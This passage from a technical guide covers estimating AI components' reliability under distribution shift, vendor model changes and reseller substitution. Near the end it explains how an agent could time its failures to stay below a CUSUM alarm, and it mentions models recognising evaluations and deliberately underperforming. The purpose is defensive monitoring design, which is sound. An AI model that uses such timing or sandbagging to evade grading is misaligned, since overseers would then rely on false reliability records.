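In the earlier example, the records say only "ambiguous", but users now send only severely ambiguous requests, where the tool is right 40% of the time instead of 80%. On a tenth of the test requests, the predicted reliability is off by 20 points and the weight is off by 5. The typical (root-mean-square) errors over the whole test set are therefore 0.063 and 1.58. The two errors are perfectly correlated, so the bound is their product, 10 points. The true error is also 10 points, since weighting gives 77.5% and the tool's actual reliability is 67.5%. Nobody can calculate these errors for a feature they haven't recorded. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael suggest using recorded features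 to judge how strong an unrecorded one might plausibly be, and reporting the worst case.

A team that has a reliability model r̂ can combine it with the weights in a "doubly robust" estimate:

R̂ = average of r̂(x) over new requests + average of w(x) · (y − r̂(x)) over old graded calls.

Suppose the model correctly predicts 95% on simple requests but predicts 70% on ambiguous ones, where the true rate is 60%. Its average over the new mix is 82.5%. On the old graded calls, the ambiguous outputs score 10 points below the prediction. They make up a tenth of those calls and each has a weight of 5, so the correction subtracts 5 points, leaving 77.5%. If the weights were wrong but the predictions right, the correction would average zero and the estimate would still be 77.5%. The estimate fails when both are wrong, and a single hidden feature can cause both errors.

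### Solving for new class frequencies

Label shift, the opposite assumption to input shift, suits tools that sort items into classes. Suppose a classifier sorts customers' messages into complaints and questions, and in tests it recognised 90% of complaints and 70% of questions. If those two rates stay the same, we can calculate the new mix from the share of messages it labels as complaints. When the true share of complaints is π, the classifier labels 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) of all messages as complaints. If it now labels 60% of messages as complaints, π is 50%, and its accuracy on the new mix is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%.

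With more classes, the same calculation uses a confusion matrix C, whose entries give the share of each true class that receives each label. If u lists how often the tool now assigns each label, the new class frequencies are

π = C⁻¹ u.

The correction for a checker's errors is the two-class case, and this calculation magnifies sampling error in the same way.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) also describes an iterative alternative. It multiplies the classifier's probability for each class by the ratio of the class's estimated new frequency to its old one, rescales the results, averages them to update the estimate, and repeats. Earlier comparisons found this more accurate than inverting the matrix, but it needs calibrated probabilities for every class. Zhang and colleagues propose a version that starts with the most confident outputs,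 adds the others one at a time, and needs only the top-ranked class to be right. They tested it on two simple image datasets. They also note that under label shift a classifier's accuracy can't fall below its recognition rate on its worst class, which is 70% for the message classifier.

The calculation goes wrong if the messages within a class change. Suppose half the messages are complaints, but customers now complain about a new product in unfamiliar terms and the classifier recognises only 75% of these complaints. It labels 52.5% of messages as complaints, so the calculation gives a complaint share of 37.5% and an accuracy of 77.5%, when the real accuracy is 72.5%. The same problem affects comparisons between two models that share a judge. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) treats such a comparison as label shift, and notes that this requires the judge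 to be equally accurate on both models' outputs. Fiedler's measurements show that judges often don't meet this requirement.

### Counting outputs above a confidence threshold

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses the confidence scores that come with a component's outputs. If the component doesn't supply any, a reliability model's predictions can serve instead. ATC has two steps:

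1. On old graded outputs, find the threshold t at which the share of outputs scoring below t equals the share that were wrong.
2. On new outputs, take the share scoring below t as the estimated error rate.

Suppose 85 of 1,000 old outputs from the search tool were wrong. The threshold is then the score that 85 of the 1,000 fall below. If 225 of 1,000 new outputs fall below it, the estimated reliability is 77.5%.

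Some outputs below the threshold are right. If, for example, 50 of the 85 low-scoring outputs were wrong and 35 were right, then another 35 wrong outputs scored above the threshold. The number of low-scoring outputs matches the number of wrong ones because the two kinds of mistake cancel, and ATC assumes that they will continue to cancel. This is a weaker requirement than calibration. On new versions of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, ATC's estimates were off by 0.8 points on average, while averaging the classifier's confidence gave estimates that were off by 6.0.

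The cancelling stops when a component starts giving wrong answers with high confidence. Suppose an update makes the search tool always treat "Georgia" as the country, which adds 100 wrong answers per 1,000 without changing any confidence scores. Actual reliability falls to 67.5%, but 225 outputs still score below the threshold, so the estimate stays at 77.5%. A search index that stopped updating would have the same effect, because the tool would return last year's figure with the same confidence as before.

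Unfamiliar inputs also cause large errors in estimated accuracy. In some of their tests, Garg and colleagues trained image classifiers on broad categories and then tested them on subtypes absent from training. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from some breeds and be tested on others. The table gives the average errors in percentage points. Importance weighting here defined the kinds of input by the classifier's confidence.

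| Dataset | Familiar subtypes: weighting | Familiar subtypes: ATC | New subtypes: weighting | New subtypes: ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 11.1 | 4.2 | 22.0 | 6.6 |
| Entity-30 | 14.5 | 7.6 | 26.9 | 10.6 |
| Living-17 | 11.1 | 4.2 | 27.0 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26 | 17.2 | 10.3 | 31.5 | 18.3 |

ATC was the better method throughout, but an error of 18 points is larger than the 14-point drop in the search tool's reliability that a team would want to detect.

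In *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on four early language models and 91 question-answering datasets. They compared ATC with a "meta-model" that predicts a model's accuracy on a new dataset from its confidence scores, sorted from lowest to highest. The meta-model beat ATC and every other baseline in 8 of 12 settings, but no method was reliable in all 12. On average, the meta-model's estimates were as accurate as those from grading 40 examples of the new task. If a component is right 77.5% of the time, an estimate from 40 examples has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but not a modest decline.

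More recent work compares how well confidence scores work after a shift. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found that the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer matched or beat trained predictors on familiar questions, and clearly beat them on unfamiliar ones. The paper's explanation is that trained predictors learn which kinds of requests are easy, and what they learn doesn't carry over to new kinds. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) bases confidence on agreement instead. When the calibration questions and the new questions were in different groups of languages, its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. Neither kind of score would reveal the stale search index, because the model that writes the answer has no information showing that the figure is old.

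### Inferring accuracy from agreement

The rate at which different models agree with each other also needs no grades. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested hundreds of image classifiers on pairs of old and new datasets. On most pairs, a model's new accuracy was a nearly linear function of its old accuracy, once both had gone through the probit function Φ⁻¹, which turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The rate at which two models agreed followed almost the same line. A team can therefore find the line from agreement and use it to predict accuracy:

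1. Run several models on the old and the new requests.
2. For each pair of models, measure how often they agree on the old requests and on the new ones.
3. Fit Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + b.
4. Put a model's old accuracy into the same equation to get its new accuracy.

For example, suppose pairs that agreed on 90% of old requests agree on 80% of new ones, and pairs that agreed on 70% now agree on 59%. These figures give a = 0.81 and b = −0.20. A component that was right on 91.5% of the old requests should be right on about 82% of the new ones. Baek and colleagues also developed a more accurate version, which uses each model's agreement with the others on the new data and needs at least three models.

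That version's average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 points on the eight datasets where the linear pattern held. It was about 5 points on two datasets where the pattern failed, one of tissue images from different hospitals and one of wildlife photographs. ATC was off by about 12 points on both. The method has an unusual advantage, since a team can use ungraded data to check whether the agreement rates form a line and distrust the estimate if they don't. But agreement and accuracy shared the same line only for neural networks, not for other types of classifier such as random forests.

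The method works only if models disagree more as their accuracy falls. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that this often doesn't happen with copies of one pretrained model. Researchers fine-tuned many copies on the same task, varying only the order of the training data or the subset they used. On new data, the copies became less accurate but kept agreeing. If agreement among copies of the search tool's model stayed at 90%, the estimate would stay at 91.5% however far accuracy fell. Starting each copy with a different random final layer made the copies diverse enough for the method to work. On one image test, this cut the average relative error from about 36% to 15%. Combining models with different pretraining also worked on language tasks.

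Flaws in the training data can also break the pattern. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that agreement systematically overestimates new accuracy when models rely on a misleading cue that was common in the old data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) showed that the relation between old and new accuracy can itself break down when models memorise wrong labels, and that stopping training early restores it.

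#### When models share errors

Current language models are more like the fine-tuned copies than like classifiers trained from scratch, because they share much of their training data and many of their mistakes. Leaked test questions don't fully explain the shared mistakes, because the average correlation between the models' errors stayed at 0.78 after *The Oracle's Fingerprint* removed the forecasting questions whose answers the models might have seen.

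Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured what such correlations do to agreement. They had 15 open models, with up to 405 billion parameters, judge whether claims were true. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

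If two models each accept 15% of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept 2.3% of false claims. That share rises to 5.6% if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, and to 6.8% if the correlation is 0.36. In one test, which used linear probes on the models' activations to read their judgements, the average correlation was 0.26 between model families and 0.36 within them. Choosing models from different families helped very little in that test. Two models both accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, and 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another kind of probe, the share was slightly higher between families. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false.

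A team can detect some of the errors two models share without graded answers. It can ask each model separately whether Chile's economy grew faster than Peru's and whether it grew no faster. Exactly one of these claims is true, so if both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. How often this happens is a lower bound on how often the models share errors. This check misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and models that rarely contradict themselves make mostly errors of that kind. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to rank claims the models agreed on by how likely they were to be false. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones.

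### Correcting automatic grades with a small new sample

A few new grades remove much of the guesswork, especially if a language model can grade everything else. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small human-graded sample to measure the automatic checker's bias and subtracts it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimator for pass/fail verdicts:

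θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ_j (ŷ_j − y_j).

Here p̂ is the checker's pass rate on many new outputs. For the m outputs that people also graded, ŷ_j is the checker's verdict and y_j is the human grade.

Suppose a checker passes 83% of 10,000 new outputs from the search tool. People grade another 200 outputs chosen at random from the same period. Among these, the checker passed 14 wrong outputs and rejected 3 correct ones, so it overstates reliability by 11/200, or 5.5 points. The corrected estimate is 77.5%, with a 95% margin of about 4 points. The 200 human grades alone would have given a margin of 5.8 points, and getting the margin down to 4 points would have taken about 410 human grades.

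The gain depends on how often the checker is wrong. GPT-4 accepted most of the invalid block-moving plans it judged, and subtracting its bias would make the estimate slightly less precise than ignoring its verdicts. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) addresses this by recalibrating the verdicts before using them. A plan that GPT-4 passed would count as 0.59 instead of 1, because people found 59% of those plans valid, and a plan it rejected would count as 0.125 instead of 0, because people found 12.5% of those valid. With enough data, the result is at least as precise as human grades alone, though with this checker 200 human grades would give only about the precision of 214. Ji and colleagues trace the approach to medical trials, where researchers measure an enzyme in the blood of every heart patient to supplement more expensive measurements of heart damage.

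PPI makes no assumption about how the requests or the tool changed. Its main condition is that the human-graded outputs are a random sample of the current ones. Grades from before the shift don't meet this condition, because the checker's bias may have been different on the old mix. Grades from outputs that users complained about don't meet it either. Pooling old and new grades is worse still, since 1,000 old grades at 91.5% and 200 new ones at 77.5% give 89%. In experiments on setting confidence thresholds for language models, *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found that pooling did no better than using the new graded examples alone.

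### Separating a changed population from faulty data

When the data a model receives shift, the world may have changed, or the data may just have been recorded incorrectly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, and more of them will then leave. But the data can look the same when a failed database join has filled the activity columns with zeros and subscribers are no more likely to leave than before.

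Methods that assume one cause do badly when the other is responsible. Importance weighting assumes the zeros come from more inactive users, so it gives extra weight to old users who really were inactive. Optimal transport matches each new record to an old one and keeps the old outcome, which is right for a recording fault but wrong for a real change in behaviour. Leest and colleagues simulated each situation and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of predicted leavers who really left with the share of actual leavers the model caught. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

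| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join failed for half the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes happened at once, the two methods did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

To address this, the researchers reproduce each change separately on old data with known outcomes. They use system logs to find how often a join failed or how stale a table was, and apply the same fault to the old records. They then weight those records to match the new population, using only columns that the fault didn't touch. Running the model on the result gives an estimate of its current performance. Running it again with one fault removed shows how much repairing that fault would improve performance.

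Both steps matter for deciding what to repair. If a corrupted table of place names caused the search tool's decline on ambiguous requests, a developer who reruns the old test set with that table will see a loss of only 2 points and may postpone the repair. The same fault causes a loss of 10 points on the current mix of requests.

Leest and colleagues tested the method by adding faults to real datasets whose populations already differed. Across 12 public datasets with missing values, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. On the streaming data, the errors were 6.8, 9.9 and 11.2 points. The method wasn't always the most accurate; on loan defaults with missing values, assuming no change gave the best estimate of F1.

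They also followed the streaming model through 12 weeks with five added faults, while the true outcomes arrived 37 days late. In week 6, a join was failing for many users, but repairing it would have gained little. A changed payment code mattered more. In week 9, the most valuable repair was to correct the units of monetary amounts. A test that ignored the change in population would have rated that repair as slightly harmful. In week 8, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled, the method missed a sharp fall in performance that none of the added faults had caused.

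The researchers created all the faults themselves and in most tests gave the method the exact list of those present. When they introduced four faults at once and disclosed only some of them, the estimates became less accurate with each fault they withheld. An orchestrator that calls a vendor's tool may not have access to the logs that would identify a fault, and would then need new graded answers to detect it.

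## Tracking a tool or agent that changes

A vendor may change a model without notice during the months a team uses it. The team's old grades then describe a version that no longer exists, and new grades arrive slowly, so the team has to decide how quickly to discard the old ones.

### How often components change

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and told them to reason step by step. Half the numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The March version of GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, in 638 characters on average. The June version skipped the reasoning and nearly always answered that the number was not prime, so it was right on almost every non-prime number but only about 2% of the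 primes.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argues that the models' behaviour had changed but not their capability. It was responding to the study's first version, which tested only primes, so a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always guessed "composite" would have scored zero. The balanced set partly addresses this objection, because no constant guess would score 84% on it, but the June score is about what a constant guess would get. Reliability with the old prompt fell whether or not capability did. The distinction matters to an orchestrator mainly when choosing a repair, since a new prompt might restore the lost accuracy. GPT-4 also improved on questions that require combining several facts, so an update can raise reliability on one kind of request and lower it on another.

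OpenAI offered the two versions as separate dated snapshots, so this change was announced. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. They asked for a one-token reply and the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because a server processes many users' requests together, so the researchers compared each token's average log-probability over 24 hourly samples with its average over the next 24. They flagged a change only if the typical difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

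The researchers found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years of monitoring, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an orchestrator that relies on five such endpoints would face a change about every 12 weeks. Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint-year. OpenAI had none in 6.9 endpoint-years, compared with about six expected at the average rate. When the researchers asked Lambda and Nebius about earlier suspected changes, both declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

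A flagged change may not affect reliability. The method can detect a single step of extra training, and one of the 37 changes was probably just a superficial change to how the model's text is split into tokens. The method can also miss changes that affect only the later part of an answer. It works only where the provider returns log-probabilities, and 23% of the reachable endpoints on the OpenRouter gateway returned them.

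Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed the need for log-probabilities. At temperature zero a model should always return its likeliest token, but on some inputs two tokens are so nearly tied that repeated calls return different ones. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie. The method has three steps:

1. Send many short inputs three times each, and keep five that produce more than one answer.
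2. Sample each of these 50 times to record how often each answer appears.
3. Later, sample each input three more times and compare.

If the model is unchanged and the ties are even, the three new answers to one input agree a quarter of the time. This happens for all five inputs in only about one of every 1,000 checks. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

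Changes that affect few requests are harder to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that began on August 5, 2025 and sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. After a routine change in how traffic was distributed, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. If, for example, misrouting had cut reliability from 95% to 70%, overall reliability would have fallen to 94.8% at first and to 91% in the worst hour. But a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some users had much worse results than average. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

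A sub-agent can also get worse while its underlying model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent in March and April 2026 to three changes in the software around the model. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. The instruction passed weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one test. Developers who called the models directly were unaffected, so testing the model alone would not have revealed the agent's problems.

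### Checking which model an interface serves

Some resellers appear to serve a different model from the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical questions through Google's own interface, but about 37% through the three resellers they examined. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test that identifies models by their typical answers. The researchers treat these failures as evidence of substitution but not proof, and their study was too short to show whether the resellers switched models over time.

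Tests that compare texts can also wrongly flag honest providers. An earlier test, Model Equality Testing, flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models because their answers differed statistically from a reference copy's. But a provider serving the right model may add its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's request, which also changes the text. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentProv* that injected system prompts made Model Equality Testing reject the correct model 67% of the time.

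Their alternative is to offer the model several tools that do the same job, such as calendar programs with different names, and record which it picks in 20 situations, 50 times each. The distance between two endpoints is the sum of the squared differences in the fraction of runs where they make each choice. To judge whether a distance is larger than chance would produce, they shuffle the endpoint labels 1,000 times and recompute it each time. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 models and gave false alarms 7% of the time when system prompts were injected. Because it is largely insensitive to system prompts, a test like this would probably have missed the length limit that made Claude Code worse, which was imposed by a system prompt.

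A provider can also replace the model on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) runs a local copy of the advertised model and scores how unlikely each returned answer is under that model. Honest differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method adjusts for a common shift, then counts the answers whose scores are still more than three standard deviations too high. When another model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases. The false alarm rate was below 7% on all 26 honest endpoints. The method did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. It detected 33% of substitutions in one such case and none in another.

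A test like this costs less than 16 cents in API charges and needs no graded calls. If the substitute were right 70% of the time instead of 95%, replacing a tenth of the requests would lower overall reliability to 92.5%. A team would need about 670 graded calls to have an 80% chance of noticing that drop. But the test doesn't estimate the new reliability, so a team should grade new calls after an alarm. Most such tests don't estimate what share of requests was replaced either, according to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026).

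### Discounted counts and sliding windows

An orchestrator can make its counts of successes and failures forget gradually. Each time a grade arrives, it multiplies both counts by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, before adding the new result:

a ← γa + success,

b ← γb + failure,

where success is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, and failure is the reverse. The estimate is a/(a + b). The Beta Reputation System can discount old outcomes in the same way. A result from k graded calls ago has weight γ^k. With γ = 0.98, a result loses half its weight after 34 more calls, and the total weight settles at 1/(1 − γ), or 50.

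Suppose a tool's reliability falls suddenly from 95% to 70%. After n further graded calls, the expected discounted estimate is

0.70 + 0.25 · 0.98ⁿ,

which drops below 80% after 46 calls. An ordinary average over 500 earlier calls, 475 of them correct, has an expected value of (475 + 0.7n)/(500 + n) and needs 750 new calls to come down to 80%.

The price of faster adjustment is a noisier estimate. While reliability p is constant, the standard error of the discounted estimate is

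√[p(1 − p) · (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)],

which is 2.2 percentage points for a 95% tool with γ at 0.98. The average over 500 calls has a standard error of 1.0 point.

| Discount factor γ | Equivalent number of equally weighted calls | Standard error at 95% | Graded calls until the expected estimate is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 19 | 5.0 points | 9 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 3.5 points | 18 |
| 0.98 | 99 | 2.2 points | 46 |
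| 0.99 | 199 | 1.5 points | 92 |
| 0.995 | 399 | 1.1 points | 183 |

These are graded calls, so a team that grades one call in 20 would make about 920 calls before the estimate with γ = 0.98 fell below 80%. If a component is rarely used, it makes sense to discount by elapsed time as well, because the vendor may update it between calls. Any prior should be left undiscounted, so that the estimate moves toward the average for similar components as the record ages. With a prior of 85% that counts as 10 observations, a discounted record of 47.5 successes and 2.5 failures gives an estimate of 93%. If the component then goes unused until that record has lost nine tenths of its weight, the estimate falls to 88%.

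A sliding window instead averages only the latest W grades. A window of 99 calls is as precise as discounting with γ at 0.98. After the same fall in reliability, the window's estimate takes 60 calls to drop below 80%, compared with 46 for discounting. But after 99 calls the window contains no grades from before the fall, while the discounted estimate is still about 3.4 points too high.

When reliability declines gradually, the best window balances sampling error against lag. If a tool is right about 90% of the time and loses one point every 100 graded calls, averaging the last 260 or so graded calls gives the smallest mean squared error. That average is 1.3 points above the current rate, with a standard error of 1.9 points. If the decline were eight times as fast, the best window would be a quarter as long. Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*,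 derive the same relation for routers: the best window is proportional to the total amount of change raised to the power −2/3. The best window is also shorter when the team grades a larger share of requests, because a short window then contains enough grades.

Their simulation gives only weak evidence for using a window of recent requests. A router chose among four imaginary models for 4,800 requests, and both the mix of tasks and the models' quality changed after requests 1,600 and 3,200. A router refitted regularly to the latest 700 requests scored 97.6% as high as one that was always given the current rates. A router that used its full history also reached 97.6%, and one that stopped learning after the first 400 requests reached 96.9%. The full history may have worked well because it was short, so a third of it came from the current period by the end. A router's choice also depends only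 on how it ranks the models, so a fairly large error in a reliability estimate may not change that choice.

### Detecting a sudden change

Discounting throws away useful evidence whenever nothing has changed. A change detector lets the orchestrator keep a long record until the grades show that it is out of date. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection, compares the usual reliability with a lower level that the team wants to catch. Each grade moves a running score by the logarithm of how much likelier that grade is at the lower level. For 95% and 70%, a wrong output adds ln(0.30/0.05), or 1.79, and a correct one subtracts ln(0.95/0.70), or 0.31. The ratio is close to six to one, so whole numbers will do:

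1. Start the score at 0.
2. Add 6 for every wrong output and subtract 1 for every correct one, but never let the score go below 0.
3. Raise an alarm when the score reaches 18.

Suppose the grades are wrong, correct, correct, wrong, wrong, correct, wrong. The score goes 6, 5, 4, 10, 16, 15, 21, and the last failure raises the alarm. At 95% reliability, long runs of correct outputs usually bring the score back to zero between failures. At 70%, the score rises by 1.1 per call on average.

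A lower threshold finds a change sooner but causes more false alarms. The table gives the average number of graded calls, starting from a score of 0 and assuming independent outcomes.

| Alarm threshold | Until a false alarm at 95% | Until an alarm at 70% | Until an alarm at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 270 | 10 | 64 |
| 18 | 1,900 | 16 | 184 |

The last column shows the weakness of tuning a detector to one size of change. With a threshold of 18, a fall to 90% takes more than ten times as long to detect as a fall to 70%.

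ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, needs no such target. Bifet and Gavaldà, who introduced it in 2007, keep a window of past grades and check it after each new one:

1. Split the window into an older part with n₀ grades and a newer part with n₁, at every possible point.
2. Compare the difference between the two averages with √[½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ)], where n is the size of the whole window and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms.
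3. If any difference is larger than its limit, drop the oldest grades and repeat.

The window therefore grows while reliability is steady and shrinks after a change. With δ at 0.05 and 500 earlier grades averaging 95%, it takes about 105 new grades averaging 70% for the difference to exceed the limit. CUSUM needed 16 because it had been set up to detect a particular change. The limit is also conservative by design, and practical versions use a tighter one based on the variance of the grades.

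Either detector can raise a false alarm when the requests change but the component doesn't. For example, a detector that watched the search tool's overall success rate would probably raise an alarm when users began sending more ambiguous requests. It is better to compare each grade with the reliability expected for that kind of request. If the tool is normally right on 60% of ambiguous requests and the team wants to catch a fall to 40%, a wrong answer adds ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to the score, and a correct one subtracts the same amount. Lee and Wong also recommend a separate test for each model, so that an update to one doesn't make the orchestrator discard what it has learned about the others.

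#### When to reset the record

When an update is announced, the team can start a new record at once, without waiting for a detector to flag a change, and keep the old success rate as a weak prior. Suppose the old rate was 95% and the team gives it the weight of 10 observations. If the new version is right only 70% of the time, the expected estimate falls to 80% after 15 new grades. It would take 750 if all 500 old grades had stayed in the average. If the update changed nothing, the estimate stays near 95%. The weight should be smaller if earlier updates changed reliability a lot. Running old graded requests through the new version is often the quickest way to get new grades, provided the answers are not out of date.

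After a CUSUM alarm, the usual estimate of when the change began is the last time the score was zero. The grades since then can start the new record, but they make the component look worse than it is, because the alarm came only after failures had accumulated. If the alarm was false, a tool that is still 95% reliable might have been wrong on four of its last seven graded calls, as in the example above, and its reliability based on those calls alone would be 43%. A team should therefore grade more calls before it stops using the component.

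### Agents that exploit a good record

The operator of an outside agent may choose when it fails. An agent that completes 19 tasks worth $10 each and then fails one worth $1,000 has a 95% success rate, but it has delivered only 16% of the total value. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (2009), Kerr and Cohen tested such strategies against published trust systems for online markets. Their simulated sellers successfully attacked these systems just by mixing honest and dishonest sales.

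Forgetting makes this easier. With γ at 0.98, one failure lowers a long perfect record from 100% to 98%, and 34 successes on low-stakes tasks recover half the loss. A change detector can be exploited too. An agent that knows the CUSUM rule above can fail every seventh graded call without ever triggering an alarm, because six correct outputs bring the score back to zero each time. Its reliability would then be 86% instead of 95%.

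Choosing at random which calls to grade largely removes this loophole, because the agent can no longer space out its graded failures. If each graded call has a one-in-seven chance of being wrong, the alarm comes after about 68 graded calls on average. Random grading works only if the agent can't recognise a check in advance. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models detected that they were being evaluated, and others in which models deliberately underperformed on tests. Grading ordinary work after the agent has returned it is therefore safer than sending special test questions. Tests of a model's identity have the same weakness, since a provider could recognise the hourly "x" and answer it with the old model.

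#### Records and limits by stakes

The most direct defence against an agent that fails only on valuable tasks is to keep a separate record for each level of stakes. The agent in the example would then have 19 successes on $10 tasks and one failure on a $1,000 task. Records for valuable tasks are short, and partial pooling can supplement them with results from low-value tasks. It should give those results little weight here, because a dishonest operator can make the two success rates differ on purpose.

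Keeping a record of high-stakes tasks can't prevent the first serious failure, so an orchestrator also needs to limit how much it entrusts to an agent at once. One way to set the limit is to compare what the agent's operator could gain by cheating with what it would lose if the agent were dropped. If an honest agent earns $2 of profit per task and can expect another 100 tasks, its good record is worth about $200 to the operator. If cheating on a task would gain the operator more than that, the orchestrator needs to require a deposit, check the work before paying, or use a different agent. The limit can rise as the operator's expected profit from future tasks grows.

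An estimate of exposure to an agent's failures should cover all work that nobody has graded yet. If an agent does ten tasks a day and errors are discovered only after 30 days, it can fail on 300 tasks before the first failure enters its record. Smaller batches and faster grading reduce this exposure even if the agent's estimated reliability stays the same.

Some losses can't be recovered. Tomašev and colleagues recommend restricting actions that are hard to undo more tightly than actions like drafting an email. Their examples include making a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an email to an outsider. Samani and Atkeson likewise describe restricting what a language model may choose and using a separate mechanism to enforce the restriction. Such a restriction applies regardless of the agent's record, so it still works if the record is faked.

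#### Returning under a new name

An agent with a bad record can often register again under another name. If newcomers start with an estimated reliability of 85%, any agent whose record has fallen below that has a reason to do so. Treating newcomers with caution removes this incentive, but it also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, players meet at random and repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and anyone can return under a new name for free. Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to accept worse treatment until they have built up a record, because a cheater who takes a new name then has to go through that treatment again. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does substantially better in their model, so some loss to honest newcomers is unavoidable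 while names are free.

When dishonest agents register repeatedly, the average new name is also less reliable than the average agent. Suppose 100 honest agents and ten dishonest ones do 1,000 tasks each. The honest agents are right 95% of the time and each keep one name. The dishonest agents are right 50% of the time and change names every ten tasks, so they make up one in 11 of the agents but use 1,000 of the 1,100 names. The average reliability of a new name is then 54%, and an orchestrator that based its starting estimate for new names on established agents would set it far too high.

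From that starting point, seven correct results in a row raise a name's expected reliability to 90%. An honest agent has a 70% chance of achieving this on the first attempt, and a dishonest one that fails at random has less than a 1% chance. But a patient cheater could do the first seven tasks properly. The cost of the trial period deters that cheater, so the seven tasks should bring in less profit than the operator could make by cheating on the eighth. An honest operator would therefore make little or no profit at first.

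A field experiment measured how much honest newcomers lose by having no reputation. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues had an established dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards under the dealer's usual name and under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more when the dealer used the usual name.

The main alternative to distrusting newcomers is to make names expensive. A registration fee or deposit discourages operators from registering repeatedly, but it also keeps out honest operators with little money. Friedman and Resnick also proposed that a trusted issuer give each person only one pseudonym per market, using cryptography so that the issuer can't tell who holds which pseudonym. For AI agents, the issuer would have to tie the name to the person or company responsible, because an operator can start any number of copies of an agent.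 Recognising the underlying model from its tool choices would not be enough, since honest and dishonest operators may well rent the same model.

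## Using reliability estimates to delegate, check and combine

An orchestrator can use a reliability estimate to choose a component, to decide whether to check its output, or to weigh one answer against another. An outdated estimate does harm only when it changes one of these decisions, and the amount of harm depends on how serious an error would be.

### Choosing who should answer

If a wrong answer costs L and calling component j costs c_j, the expected cost of using that component is

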